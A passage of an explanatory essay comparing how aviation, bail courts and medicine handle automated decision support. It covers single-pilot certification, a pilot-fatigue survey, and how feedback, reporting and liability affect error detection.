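Supporters also expect airlines to save money. Rutten and colleagues thought savings were possible if regulators let pilots work longer shifts, but found no sign of plans to do so.

Pilots' unions reject the idea. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't make up for the loss of one. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, takes the 2025 study to mean that the plan has stalled for now. The association's president, Tanja Harter, had warned in January 2025 that the concept was "still alive", according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*.

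Neither unions nor manufacturers are neutral about single-pilot certification, because unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) says that EASA paused its work after strong union opposition, while the agency itself cites safety. Both union opposition and safety concerns may have mattered, since EASA had put cockpit technology first in its January plan, months before the final study appeared.

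The second pilot is a less reliable safeguard than the rules assume. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 7,200 pilots had at least one microsleep, a few seconds of involuntary sleep, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. The result supports keeping a second pilot, who might be awake when the first is not, but it also means that today's two-pilot flights are an imperfect benchmark for safety.

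### Feedback, reporting and harm

Pilots usually learn quickly whether a decision was right, because their instruments show when the aircraft strays from its intended speed or altitude. A judge who releases a defendant may wait months for news of another arrest, and the Utah trial followed people for two years. In medicine, staff can see low oxygen within minutes, but a missed cancer may not appear until two years after a mammogram. Doctors are therefore much more likely to learn when to trust software in tasks where they see the outcome quickly.

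Aviation also requires airlines to report serious incidents, and independent investigators publish their findings on accidents, so one crew's mistake can change training at other airlines. Courts have no equivalent for bail decisions that turn out badly, and a hospital's records may contain nothing that links an injury to a chatbot. But aviation's reporting depends on trust. In the fatigue survey, only 11.9% of pilots trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue, and 24.2% said they flew when unfit without reporting it.

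A pilot who misses an error may die with the passengers, so pilots have an unusually strong reason to check the automation. When a judge's or doctor's decision causes physical harm, other people suffer it, though the judge or doctor may be blamed. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. This encourages needless detention, much as fear of a lawsuit may lead a radiologist to order needless tests.

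Mistaken detentions are also hard to detect, because a person in jail can't show that she would have stayed out of trouble. In medicine, how easily mistakes are detected depends on the decision. Biopsies and cancer registries expose many mistakes in reading mammograms. But if an insurer follows an algorithm and refuses to pay for a scan, the disease the scan would have found may stay hidden, and the refusal will look correct. Aviation is therefore a better guide to medical decisions whose errors soon come to light, and the courts to decisions like that refusal.
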